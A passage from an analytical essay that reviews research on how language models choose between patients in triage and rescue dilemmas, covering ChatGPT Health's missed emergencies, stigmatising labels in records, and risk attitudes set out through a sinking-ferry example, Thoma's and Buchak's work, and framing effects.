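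A variation on hip replacement offers limited evidence of how models choose when patients' prospects differ. Smoking does not cause the hip condition, but it does complicate recovery. On average, models chose the non-smoker in 23% of hip cases, compared with 16% of kidney cases and 12% of lung cancer cases. The difference was not statistically significant across models, and a few models accounted for most of it. Claude Haiku without extended reasoning chose the non-smoker in 85% of hip cases, although it drew lots in every kidney and lung case. It apparently gave weight to smoking when it affected how well treatment would work.

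Models' choices also depended more than people's on what Patient B had known. Without extended reasoning, models gave Patient A the kidney 37.4% of the time if Patient B had known that the behaviour was risky, but 12.6% of the time if Patient B had no easy way to find out. People's answers hardly changed. It made little difference whether Patient B had never heard of the risk or had received false reassurance from a person or an AI system.

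Not every model fitted the pattern. Llama-4-Scout almost always chose Patient A and never drew lots. GPT-5.4-mini gave the kidney to Patient B, who had the unhealthy past, in about 20% of trials, compared with 3.2% for people. A 2025 study by Dickerson and colleagues found that models rarely chose to flip a coin in a similar setting. Hosseini and colleagues still got random draws when they used the wording "flip a coin", so they attribute the difference to their patients, who differed only in past behaviour. If they are right, models draw lots only when they have no other basis for choosing, which is much narrower than treating everyone as equal.

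### Fair shares of treasure

Models also apply strict standards of equality when no lives are at stake. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked language models questions that 150 people had already answered. In each question, four people divide ten items, and the participant decides whether their own share is acceptable. In one example, a pirate values the whole treasure at $236 and receives items worth $73. The share is proportional because it is worth more than $59, a quarter of the total, but the pirate may still envy someone whose items look better.

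Among the seven models in the main comparison, agreement with the matching human answers ranged from 55% to 67%, where tossing a coin would give about 50%. More capable models were no closer to people, and some were further away. People often accepted a share that met a weaker standard of fairness, while the models more often required that nobody prefer another person's share. When they could swap shares, people sometimes agreed to a swap that helped somebody else but made their own share worse, while the models essentially never did.

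The models here were judging what they themselves received, so the results are a poor guide to how they would divide care between two strangers. The standard they favoured, that no one should have reason to envy another, is also impossible to meet in a rescue where only one person can be saved.

### Missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals

In most real triage, patients differ medically, and a program has to judge how ill they are as well as what to do. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for the public in January 2026. They wrote 60 descriptions of patients and varied details such as race, sex and what the patient's family said about the symptoms, which produced 960 cases. The tool had to choose one of four levels of urgency for each case.

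In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), the tool told a patient who needed an emergency department to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. This result got the most attention. The tool also overstated the urgency of 65% of cases that people could safely have monitored at home, though it never sent any of those patients to an emergency department.

The 52% failure rate comes from 64 responses about only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The tool underrated the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and the ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. It made no such mistake in a further 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. Including those responses lowers the failure rate to 17%.

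The asthma failures were still serious. In its explanation, the tool listed the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide, an early sign of breathing trouble, but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues say no experienced clinician would delay treatment in such cases.

Bad advice of this kind can have two causes. A program may underestimate the probability of an emergency. Or it may estimate the probability correctly but give too little weight to the harm of missing one, compared with the burden of an unnecessary visit. More medical knowledge would help with the first problem but not the second.

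Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, used the same cases to separate the two. Let p be the probability that a patient needs emergency care, M the cost of missing an emergency, and F the cost of a false alarm. If a program doesn't refer the patient, the expected cost is p × M. If it does, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Referral therefore has the lower expected cost when:

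p > F ÷ (F + M)

| Cost of a missed emergency compared with a false alarm | Refer if the chance of an emergency is above | Advice for a patient with a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as high | 9% | Go to the emergency department |
| The same | 50% | Do not go |
| One tenth as high | 91% | Do not go |

All three rows could come from programs that agree perfectly about the medicine.

The researchers tested six models, each at three levels of reasoning. They asked for the probability of an emergency and for a recommendation in separate queries, then worked out which cost ratio best explained the recommendations. On the original cases, the models distinguished emergencies from other cases very well, with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99. Counting borderline cases as emergencies lowered the AUCs to between 0.88 and 0.94 for the four models they compared most closely.

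Without instructions on how to weigh missed emergencies against false alarms, the other model families in the main comparison caught 94% to 100% of clear emergencies and sent 12% to 28% of other patients to hospital unnecessarily. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% and sent about 10% of other patients unnecessarily. The researchers then told GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly ran the tool, that missing an emergency was five or ten times as bad as a false alarm. This increased the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50% and did not increase unnecessary referrals.

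Yamin and colleagues take this as evidence that much of the original failure was an error of weighting. It probably was, but such a large improvement without more false alarms is a little hard to explain by weighting alone. A program that only changes its weights will usually have to raise more false alarms to catch more emergencies. If it catches many more without doing so, it was probably also applying its old weights inconsistently. Yamin and colleagues allow for this, since ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have permitted at the same rate of false alarms. They also had no access to the tool's instructions, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

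Another weakness of estimating a model's priorities this way is that most of the models gave poorly calibrated probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance of an emergency to patients whose real chance is 60%, and refers anyone it rates above 30%. Its own figures imply that it treats a missed emergency as more than twice as bad as a false alarm, but given the real chances, it behaves as if a false alarm were worse. The second description matters more to a hospital. Yamin and colleagues suggest choosing the cut-off from cases that local doctors have reviewed, which avoids some of the problem.

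The default cost ratios varied considerably between models and reasoning levels, but all of them put more weight on missed emergencies. Most of the more capable models changed their advice when given different ratios, though the Claude models changed theirs less than instructed.

These results count directly against the maximising claim. A program that aimed only to maximise the survival of the patient asking for advice, and treated hospital visits as free of danger, would refer everyone with any chance of an emergency. None of the main models came close to this. Each balanced survival against unnecessary visits, at a rate its users had not chosen and could not easily have guessed.

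Other tests suggest that the failures of ChatGPT Health are not typical of every medical program. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports 150 responses from each of three newer models to questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 4.7% of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. In the high-risk cases, the figures were 8%, 16% and 22%. The cases differed from those in the earlier study, so these rates don't measure improvement. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested a platform designed for doctors and stated their conclusion in the title of their paper, *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*.

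OpenAI told Pulse Today that the study of ChatGPT Health did not reflect how people typically use it. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect ChatGPT Health to do worse in real use, because people leave out symptoms that a doctor would have written down. But people can also answer follow-up questions, which the test did not allow, so it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

### Labels in patients' records

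A tool that ranks patients well from neutral descriptions can still make mistakes when a record contains prejudicial information. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes an experiment by Philip Jarrett and colleagues, published in npj Digital Medicine. Using real emergency records from two American hospitals, they paired patients who had looked equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. They then asked several models which patient in each pair should have priority.

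With neutral information, the models picked the patient who later deteriorated well over half the time. The researchers then added a detail to that patient's record, testing 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons. Describing the patient as a frequent user of the emergency department reversed the model's choice in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and adding a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. The results varied a lot from model to model. Race, language and insurance status did not consistently harm patients.

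The wording of a patient's history also mattered. A phrase such as "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" counted against a patient less than a stigmatising description of the same history, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Frequent visits could reasonably suggest that a patient is less likely to be seriously ill on any one visit, but it is harder to justify a choice that depends on how politely somebody described those visits.

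The experiment does not show whether the models thought the frequent visitor was less ill, an error of prediction, or gave that patient less priority despite thinking the patients equally ill, an error of weighting. Asking separately for a probability, as Yamin and colleagues did, could help distinguish the two. In both cases, the patient more likely to deteriorate waits longer, which is unfair and may also lead to deaths.

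Remarks from people around the patient also affected ChatGPT Health's recommendations. In borderline cases, adding a remark from family or friends that played down the symptoms raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Just over half of all the changes were towards less urgent care.

Human staff have similar faults. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intolerance* that clinicians often use stigmatising language in their notes unintentionally, and that it distorts the decisions of other clinicians who read them. They also report that it skews language models' decisions. A hospital that replaced a prejudiced reader with a language model might therefore keep much of the prejudice. But the hospital could delete stigmatising phrases from every record before the model reads it, which is easier than stopping a nurse from noticing them.

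### Implied exchange rates between lives

Another way to study default priorities is to work out how many lives of one kind a model treats as equal to one life of another. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and used the answers to score each outcome, much as the kidney researchers had scored patients. They reported that GPT-4o's answers implied different values for lives in different countries. This is disturbing because nationality has nothing to do with how much someone would gain from a rescue.

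The size of such an exchange rate needs careful interpretation. Suppose a model's score for saving N people from a given country is:

score = a × ln(N) + b

Here b is higher for countries the model favours, and a measures how much its answers depend on the number of people. If two countries have the same a and their values of b differ by 0.7, their scores are equal when the ratio between the two numbers of people is e^(0.7 ÷ a). One life in the favoured country therefore counts as much as about two in the other if a is 1, and about ten if a is 0.3. The preference for the country is the same size in both cases, so a very unequal exchange rate can come partly from a model's low sensitivity to the number of people.

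Forced choices add to the difficulty. A model that has to pick between two nationalities will reveal some ranking, even if it would have drawn lots if allowed, as most models did when Hosseini and colleagues gave them that option.

Still, the answers are too consistent to be random. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) applied the same general method to seven newer models, asking about religions, animals, countries and policies. The researchers fitted scores to some of each model's choices and used them to predict the rest. The predictions were 94.4% correct on average and at least 88.9% correct for every model and subject. The researchers then used these rankings in experiments on behaviour and found what the paper's subtitle calls a "utility-behavior gap", meaning that a model can rank outcomes consistently when asked without working harder for the ones it ranks highly.

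### Inconsistent answers

A model that predicts its own answers well on one kind of question may be less consistent when the question changes slightly. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested this in *Incoherent by Design?* with Mistral-7B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B, three fairly small models that anyone can download. They told each model to reason from a particular moral theory, based on duties, consequences or virtues, and then asked it three versions of a question about the same situation.

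The researchers compared the answers by translating them into formal statements about what was obligatory, permissible or forbidden. Two answers from the same model contradict each other if, for example, a medic must treat the sickest patient first according to one but may pass that patient over in the same circumstances according to the other. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78%, depending on the theory and the situation.

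This is alarming if it holds more widely. However, the versions of a question raised slightly different moral tensions, so some differences between answers may have been justified. Another AI system, Gemini, worked with human annotators on the translation into logic and could have introduced contradictions that the original answers did not contain. Larger models may also do better. In the kidney study, individual models often gave the same answer in most of their trials, although the researchers repeated the question rather than rephrasing it.

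When a model's answers are inconsistent, so that the outcome depends on how a doctor phrases the question, its choice between two patients is as arbitrary as a coin toss. But a coin toss gives both patients the same chance and nobody can influence it, whereas with the model, patients whose doctors have learned the right phrases will do better.

### What written dilemmas can measure

Some tests avoid moral disagreement by using cases with agreed answers. The TRIAGE benchmark of 2024, for example, scores models' answers about mass-casualty incidents against medical protocols. This check is useful because a program that can't apply the rules ambulance crews use shouldn't be in charge of triage, but a high score does not show ethical judgement.

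Under START, for example, a model can correctly give a black tag to someone who still isn't breathing with an open airway by remembering the rule, without considering whether it is right to leave the person. The people who wrote the protocol made that decision. A model that suggested the proposed blue tag instead would be marked wrong whether it had a good moral reason or had never heard of START. An examiner has to ask for the model's reasons to tell a moral disagreement from a gap in medical knowledge.

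When a test has no agreed answer, a researcher can record that a model chose justice 70% of the time, but not whether that was too high. Moor advised giving justifications more weight when the standard of competence is unclear. Zhao and colleagues asked models for a single letter to stop them from hedging or refusing, so their results include no justifications. The results can show which way the models lean, but letters alone probably wouldn't be enough to establish even a human ethicist's competence.

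Written dilemmas also begin after someone has found the two patients, decided what is wrong with them, and ruled out helping both. The models that drew lots for a kidney might have acted quite differently if they could have asked how long each patient could wait.

Some direct evidence suggests that models do not always act as their answers imply. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from questions and used them to predict the same models' behaviour in the final round of each game, where a player has no later moves to plan for and should simply choose the outcome it prefers. The predictions did not match what the models did. The mismatch was most consistent for the models' own payoffs, while for their partners' payoffs and the environment it depended on the game and the model. The games involved money, not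 rescues, but the results are a reason to doubt that a model's answer about which of two drowning people to save would predict what it did if it controlled the rescue boat.

Medics' written answers predicted some of their behaviour in virtual-reality emergencies, and language models could go through similar simulations. Jarrett and colleagues recommend running any triage model on a hospital's past patients and comparing its priorities with what happened to them. This test would catch a model that pushes frequent visitors down the queue, but it would be less reliable for patients whom doctors had given up on early.

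## Risking some lives for a chance to save everyone

Unlike in most written dilemmas, rescuers in a real emergency may have to decide whether to try a plan that could save everyone but might save nobody. One claim is that a computer would always refuse such a plan, while a human might try it.

### One emergency and three aims

Suppose a ferry is sinking with eight people on deck and two trapped in a cabin below. Under Plan A, a lifeboat crew is certain to save the eight on deck, but the two in the cabin drown. Under Plan B, which someone first has to think of, the crew tows the ferry towards a sandbank. All ten live if the ferry gets there, and all ten drown if it capsizes on the way. The tow succeeds with probability p.

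The crew could have at least three different aims:

| Aim | Plan A | Plan B | Choose Plan B when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most expected survivors | 8 | 10 × p | p is above 80% |
| Best chance that all ten survive | 0% | p | p is above 0% |
| Best chance that someone survives | 100% | p | Never |

At p = 85%, a program that maximises expected survivors chooses Plan B, which has 8.5 expected survivors compared with 8 for the alternative. At p = 60%, Plan B has only 6 expected survivors, so the program rejects it.

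A program that maximises the chance that all ten survive would tow the ferry even if the tow had a 1% chance of working and a 99% chance of drowning everyone. A program that maximises the chance that someone survives would never tow it. That aim would make sense if someone had to survive to warn another ship.

The risk claim is therefore false if it means that a computer cannot gamble with lives. A programmer can make a program gamble by changing its objective function. A program that decides against towing the ferry does so because of its objective function and its estimate of p.

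When a captain and a program make different choices, the difference may come from the estimated chance of success or from priorities, and the choices alone don't show which. If the captain tows the ferry and the program would not, he may care more about leaving nobody behind. Or he may want the same thing as the program's makers but think the tow has a 90% chance of working, perhaps because he remembers the tows that worked. To find out, we could ask him how likely the tow is to work, and then the lowest chance at which he would still try it. Researchers separated probabilities from priorities in much the same way when they studied emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed.

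### The case for gambling at 60%

Someone could accept that the tow has only a 60% chance of working and still think it right to try. Plan B raises the survival chances of the two people in the cabin from zero to 60% and lowers those of the eight on deck from 100% to 60%. The expected number of survivors rises by 1.2 among the two and falls by 3.2 among the eight.

But suppose we ask what each person could reasonably accept. Under Plan A, each of the two people in the cabin loses a 60% chance of living, which is more than the 40 percentage points that each of the eight on deck loses under Plan B. Someone who shares Taurek's refusal to add up different people's losses could think this settles the matter. Comparing people one at a time favours the tow whenever p is greater than 1 − p, that is, above 50%.

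Plan B also treats all ten people alike, since they have the same chance and live or die together. Under Plan A, the lifeboat leaves without the two in the cabin, and they might hear it go.

These are serious reasons, but comparing people one at a time has consequences that are hard to accept. Suppose the ferry has 1,000 people aboard and only one is in the cabin. The tow still lowers each deck passenger's chance of survival by 40 percentage points and raises the cabin passenger's by 60, so the comparison favours the tow. Yet an average of 400 people would die with the tow, compared with one under Plan A.

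The case for gambling also depends on everyone knowing who is in the cabin. If all ten knew that two of them would be trapped but not which two, each would have an 80% chance under Plan A and 60% under Plan B, so all would have a selfish reason to prefer Plan A. If the crew could choose which two to leave, drawing lots would also give everyone a better chance than the tow. The argument for the tow is strongest when the water has already determined which two would die under Plan A and everyone knows who they are.

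Consent could change the answer. The eight might accept the risk because they are parents of the two, or shipmates who have all promised never to abandon one another. If all eight agree to the tow, none of them can complain of being put at risk, though the tow still has two fewer expected survivors. If one refuses, the crew has to justify the tow to that person, which would be harder still if the eight were already ashore and had to go back.

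Without consent, the case for gambling at 60% seems too weak, mainly because of what it implies for the larger ferry. The case is much stronger when p is just under 80%. At 78%, gambling lowers the expected number of survivors by only 0.2, and many people might accept that to avoid leaving anyone behind.

A programmer who disagreed could include that view in the objective function. Suppose the program counts each survivor as 1 and adds a bonus of b if everyone lives. At 60%, Plan B scores 0.6 × (10 + b), which exceeds 8 if b is more than about 3.3. So a program that counts leaving nobody behind as four extra lives would tow the ferry. The programmer would have to defend that figure, but a captain who tows at 60% to leave nobody behind is acting on a similar one without calculating it.

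### When people are more cautious than programs

*Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma, 2022) describes a case in which humans may be more cautious than a computer, although the popular claim assumes that humans take more risks. A computerised rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody.

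Sending the team to the second accident would save 1.5 people on average, compared with 1 at the first. A risk-neutral decision-maker considers only the average, so it would choose the second. A risk-averse one will accept a lower average for less variation in the possible results, and may choose the first. Thoma expects that many people with time to think would choose the first, and she sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. Her expectation is plausible, though she has not surveyed people. She also considers a version in which the chance of saving three people is only 34%. The average is then 1.02, so a risk-neutral program would still give up a certain rescue for that chance.

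Thoma points out that designers usually make artificial agents risk neutral by having them maximise the average value of an objective function. If the function counts every life equally, the agent will gamble whenever doing so saves even slightly more lives on average. In the ferry case, it would tow with an 81% chance of saving everyone, while many human captains would probably take the eight who were certain to live. This is the opposite of what the risk claim predicts.

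Designers could make such a program more cautious by giving less value to each additional life. But to prefer Plan A at 85%, the program would have to assign the last two lives less than 15% of the value of saving all ten, although they are 20% of the people. A captain who chooses Plan A at 85% would probably deny that he values anyone less and say that he didn't want to risk losing everyone.

### Buchak's defence of risk aversion

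The captain's explanation does not fit expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice. The theory holds that a rational person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of how to pursue one's goals rationally and lists risk aversion among four major challenges to it.

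Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, summarises a theory that allows for risk aversion without valuing anyone's life less. Besides values and probabilities, a person has an attitude to risk, which Buchak represents with a function r. It converts the probability of doing at least a certain amount better into the weight that this improvement receives. The value of a gamble is:

value of the worst outcome + r(chance of doing better than the worst) × (gain from the worst to the next worst) + and so on up to the best outcome

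The function r must give 0 for a probability of 0 and 1 for a probability of 1, and it can never fall as the probability rises. If r(p) = p, the formula is the same as expected utility. If r(p) = p², a benefit with an 80% chance gets a weight of 0.64 instead of 0.8, so guaranteed benefits matter relatively more.

If each life counts as 1, Plan B is worth r(p) × 10, because the worst outcome of the tow is that nobody survives. Plan A is worth 8 whichever function is used for r. Buchak gives the first function below as an example of a cautious attitude and the third as an example of a bold one, and the fourth is even bolder.

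| Risk function | Plan B at 85% | Plan B at 60% | Choose Plan B when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| p² | 7.2 | 3.6 | 89% |
| p | 8.5 | 6.0 | 80% |
| Square root of p | 9.2 | 7.7 | 64% |
| Cube root of p | 9.5 | 8.4 | 51% |

Even someone with the square-root attitude would refuse to tow at 60%. If lives saved are all that counts, only someone with an unusually strong taste for risk would choose the tow then.

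Buchak's main evidence that risk aversion can be rational is a puzzle called the Allais paradox. It is usually about money, but it also works with lives. Suppose rescuers can either save five people for certain or take a gamble with an 89% chance of saving five, a 10% chance of saving ten and a 1% chance of saving nobody. In a second choice, they can take either an 11% chance of saving five or a 10% chance of saving ten, with nobody saved otherwise. It seems reasonable to take the certain rescue in the first choice and the chance of saving ten in the second.

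No one who maximises expected utility can choose both the certain rescue of five people in the first case and, in the second, a 0.10 chance of saving ten over a 0.11 chance of saving five. Let v(5) and v(10) be the values of saving five and ten people, with saving nobody worth 0. Choosing the certain rescue requires v(5) > 0.89 × v(5) + 0.10 × v(10), which simplifies to 0.11 × v(5) > 0.10 × v(10). The second choice requires the reverse. Both choices make sense if r(p) = p² and value equals the number of people saved. In the first case, the certain rescue is then worth 5 and the gamble about 4.95. In the second, the chance of saving ten is worth 0.10 and the chance of saving five about 0.06.

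A review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes three responses to such cases. One can reject expected utility theory, call the choices irrational, or redescribe the outcomes so that the choices fit the theory. Someone might say, for instance, that saving nobody is worse when a guaranteed rescue was available, because the rescuer will be to blame. Buchak rejects the last two responses. She argues that people who choose this way have consistent values and reason consistently about how to realise them, and that expected utility theory describes only one of several rational attitudes to risk.

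Her argument is persuasive for choices that affect only the person choosing, as in her example of someone deciding between a job at a risky start-up and a dull but stable one. But a rescuer's attitude to risk affects other people, who may not share it. A victim at Thoma's second accident could ask why she should lose a 50% chance of living because the rescuer dislikes uncertainty.

*Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) extends Buchak's theory so that the best or worst possible outcome can have infinite weight. Giving the best outcome infinite weight is similar to aiming to save everyone, since a rescuer following this rule would tow the ferry at any p above zero. But the rule still counts improvements in the other outcomes. Suppose the crew could carry a raft that would save five people if the ferry capsized, without affecting the chance of reaching the sandbank.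 Easwaran's rule would favour carrying it. There is good reason not to build a program that maximises only the chance that all ten survive, because it would rank carrying the raft no higher than leaving it behind.

### The same gamble a hundred times

Thoma thinks the people who design the rescue centre see it very differently from a human coordinator. A coordinator might face such a choice once in a career, while a designer decides how a large number of programs will behave in many emergencies. Suppose the designer has to choose one policy for 100 separate cases of Thoma's example.

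Over 100 independent cases, always going to the first accident saves exactly 100 people. Always going to the second, with a 50% chance of success each time, saves 150 on average. It saves fewer than 100 only if the team succeeds 33 times or fewer, which has a probability of about 0.04%, or roughly one in 2,300. Insisting on the safe option across so many cases seems unreasonable. Thoma concludes that, from a designer's point of view, each program should be risk neutral, even though a person facing a single case is permitted to be cautious.

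This leaves designers with what Thoma calls a hard choice. They can copy people's considered judgements about single cases, but the overall result will almost certainly be worse. Or they can make programs risk neutral, though the programs will then sometimes choose differently from a thoughtful person in the same position. She doesn't think the answer is obvious, and it may differ from one use to another.

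*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) similarly distinguishes between treating an AI agent as a proxy that should copy its user's attitude to risk and treating it as a tool whose attitude its developers should set or tightly limit. Thoma suggests that a proxy could have an adjustable risk setting. If its makers didn't know the user's attitude, they could give it the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, on the principle that it is better to be cautious when choosing for someone else.

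The argument from repetition is strong in her main example because the gamble saves 50% more people on average. It is much weaker when the advantage is small. If the chance of saving three is 34%, the risky policy still has about a 46% chance of saving fewer people over 100 cases. That chance falls below 1% only after more than 27,000 cases. No rescue centre will face that many, but a self-driving car company might well face that many dangerous moments.

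The argument also depends on the cases being independent and the program's probabilities being accurate. Suppose ferry rescue programs all estimate an 85% chance that towing will succeed when the real chance is 70%. Over 100 ferries with ten people each, towing would save about 700 people instead of the predicted 850, while Plan A would save 800. Repeating the decision doesn't correct an error that every copy of a program shares. Human captains also make mistakes, but they don't all make the same one, so a designer has a reason for caution that a single captain lacks.

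If towing has a 60% chance of success, always towing would save an average of 600 people over 100 ferries instead of 800, and the chance of saving more than 800 is less than one in 100,000. At 85%, it would save an average of 850, with about a 7% chance of saving fewer than 800. So a designer who thinks about many ferries has good reason to choose towing at 85% and reject it at 60%, even though a cautious captain would refuse the first gamble and a heroic captain would take the second.

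This is a difference between deciding one case and setting a policy, and it applies to humans too. The people who wrote the START protocol were choosing for thousands of accidents they would never see. Thoma notes that rules have had only limited control over human drivers and rescuers, who often have no time to reflect, and that we excuse them for not following guidelines. We are less likely to excuse a program that doesn't follow rules its designers had months to write.

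### How wording changes people's choices

Designers who want a computer to copy people's attitudes to risk first have to find out what those attitudes are. In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people's answers can depend on how the question is worded. In their best-known example, people choose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatens 600 people. One will save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody.

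Both programmes have 200 expected survivors, so a risk-neutral person has no preference between them. People tend to choose the one that saves 200 people for certain. But when the programmes are described in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying for certain under one and a one-in-three chance that nobody dies under the other, people tend to gamble. Psychologists call this a framing effect, because only the description has changed.

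On the ferry, a captain might choose Plan A when told that it saves eight people, but choose Plan B when told that Plan A leaves two to drown. It is unclear which choice a program should copy. This is a problem for the idea that machines should follow human judgements about single cases, but it doesn't refute the idea, because Thoma means considered judgements. We could show the captain both descriptions and ask him to decide again.

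It also weakens the popular claim. A person who risks everything to save everyone may be acting on a conviction that nobody should be left behind, but the choice may also depend on which half of the facts the person was told.

### How language models gamble

In recent tests, language models sometimes chose the riskier option. The tests also suggest that models differ from one another at least as much as they differ from people.

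In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked 20 models and 360 people in the United States to choose between money gambles. They compared the answers with those of an imaginary agent that always chooses the highest average payoff. Among the best-known models, those trained to reason step by step matched this agent closely, with correlations of 0.86 to 1, while conversational models had correlations below 0.5. The correlation for people was only 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend not to choose the highest average payoff.

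The reasoning models' choices hardly changed when the researchers described the same gamble as a possible loss instead of a possible gain. The conversational models' choices changed a lot, more than people's did. If these results carry over from money to lives, a reasoning model told to save as many people as possible would probably tow the ferry at 85% and refuse at 60%.

A model's attitude to risk is also easy to change. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) studied a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, choosing between a sure sum and a gamble. Without further instructions, it switched sharply to the gamble once the average payoff exceeded the sure sum. It almost never gambled when told to take on a fearful state of mind. An angry state of mind made it gamble even when the average payoff was lower than the sure sum.

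One of their results gives some support to the risk claim. When the averages were equal, the model strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown chance. An untried rescue usually has an unknown chance of success, so a model with this preference might reject it even if its best estimate of p was favourable. But people often have the same preference.

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested six models on a version of the disease problem and on similar problems about money, equipment and forest. The models were from 2025 or earlier and answered without a reasoning step. When they saw only the problems, they chose the certain option 83% to 100% of the time if the wording described gains, and 5% to 70% if it described losses.

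In other trials, the models could first read up to four cards with more details about the options. These details mostly counted against the gamble, so they should have made the models more cautious. The table shows results only for the outbreak.

| Model | Chose the certain option: "200 people are saved" | Chose the certain option: "400 people will die" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 66% |
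| Qwen3 235B | 100% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 81% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 44% |

All six models sometimes risked 600 imaginary lives for a chance to save everyone, and GPT-4o-mini did so more than half the time when the wording mentioned deaths. The reason is less clear, but Chandramouli and Gernand suggest that the models may have recognised a textbook problem or responded to the explicit mention of deaths. The two descriptions may also not be exactly equivalent, since "200 people are saved" doesn't strictly specify what happens to the other 400.

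The subject of a problem can matter as much as its wording. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (Payne, 2025) gave five models a choice of three options with the same average outcome in several stories. In a story about a championship game, the models chose the riskiest option 86% of the time when their team was losing and less than 1% of the time when the score was level. In a story about changing careers, they were more cautious when facing a loss. The effect disappeared when Payne gave two of the models the same choices as pure mathematics.

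The championship result is less irrational than it looks. The losing team was 15 points behind with two minutes left, and the safe play would only have stopped it from falling another half a point behind. A coach who wants to win, rather than to have the best average score, would normally choose the riskiest option in that position, which was an all-out attack. The models' choices may have served a different aim from the one Payne's averages measured, just as a captain who wants all ten people to live has a different aim from one who counts expected survivors.

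*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven models on matched sets of high-stakes questions. In about a third of the sets, stating the same probability as a gain or a loss changed the type of recommendation. Most of these changes were to or from an uncertain answer, rather than between opposite firm recommendations. Converting the probabilities to a standard form before the model answered reduced the effect.

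A rescue service could go further and leave the choice to a simple program. The model would estimate how many people each plan would save and how likely each plan was to work, and the program would compare those estimates with a threshold that people had set in advance. The dispatcher's wording could still affect the estimate of p. But if the estimate was 60% and the threshold was 80%, the crew would get the same instruction whether the dispatcher had written that eight people could be saved or that two would drown.

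## Inventing a rescue that was not among the options

A program with a threshold can compare plans, but somebody has to think of them first, as somebody did with the tow on the sinking ferry. A decision-maker can be good at choosing among options but poor at inventing new ones, or the reverse.

Finding a new option can save more people than choosing the best of the existing ones. If the tow has an 85% chance of success, the better of the two plans has 8.5 expected survivors. Suppose a sailor then remembers a ventilation hatch above the cabin. Opening it gives each of the two people below a 95% chance of getting out and does not endanger the eight on deck. Expected survivors rise to 9.9, and nobody has to decide whether to risk the eight to save the two.

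According to the invention claim, a computer can choose from a list of options but never add to it. Whether that is true depends partly on how we describe the options, and the claim is only interesting if they are plans. A pilot can move the controls in the same ways on every flight, so if we list movements, no pilot has ever added an option. If we list plans, such as "return to the airport", the list is short, and someone can add to it by combining familiar movements in an unfamiliar way.

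The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. In an emergency, an idea only has to be new to the rescuer, because whether someone else has already had it doesn't affect whether it saves anyone.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

The best-known argument that computers cannot originate anything dates from 1843, when the mathematician Ada Lovelace described the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. If people wrote the instructions that determine a machine's every step, then anything new in the result seems to have come from those people.

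Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replied that machines often took him by surprise, usually because he had not calculated carefully enough what they would do. If that surprise was in his mind and no credit to the machine, he argued, the same could be said when a person or a book surprises us. He also thought that the objection rested on the mistaken assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody who reads them can see the best opening. Programmers can therefore write every instruction and still not know what the program will do.

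Turing also asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work did not just come from what they had been taught. This reply matters most for rescues, because if having been taught rules out originality, then pilots and doctors cannot be original either.

Turing compared minds to an atomic pile. If the pile is below a critical size, a neutron entering it causes a small disturbance that dies away, but above that size the disturbance keeps growing. Turing thought most human minds were below the critical size, because an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in return. He wondered whether a machine could be above it, and he suggested building machines that learn instead of programming everything in advance.

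These replies show that Lovelace's argument does not prove that a computer cannot invent a rescue, but they don't show that it can. A computer can surprise people without finding an action that works. For example, a program that picked actions at random would surprise everybody, but it would save almost nobody.

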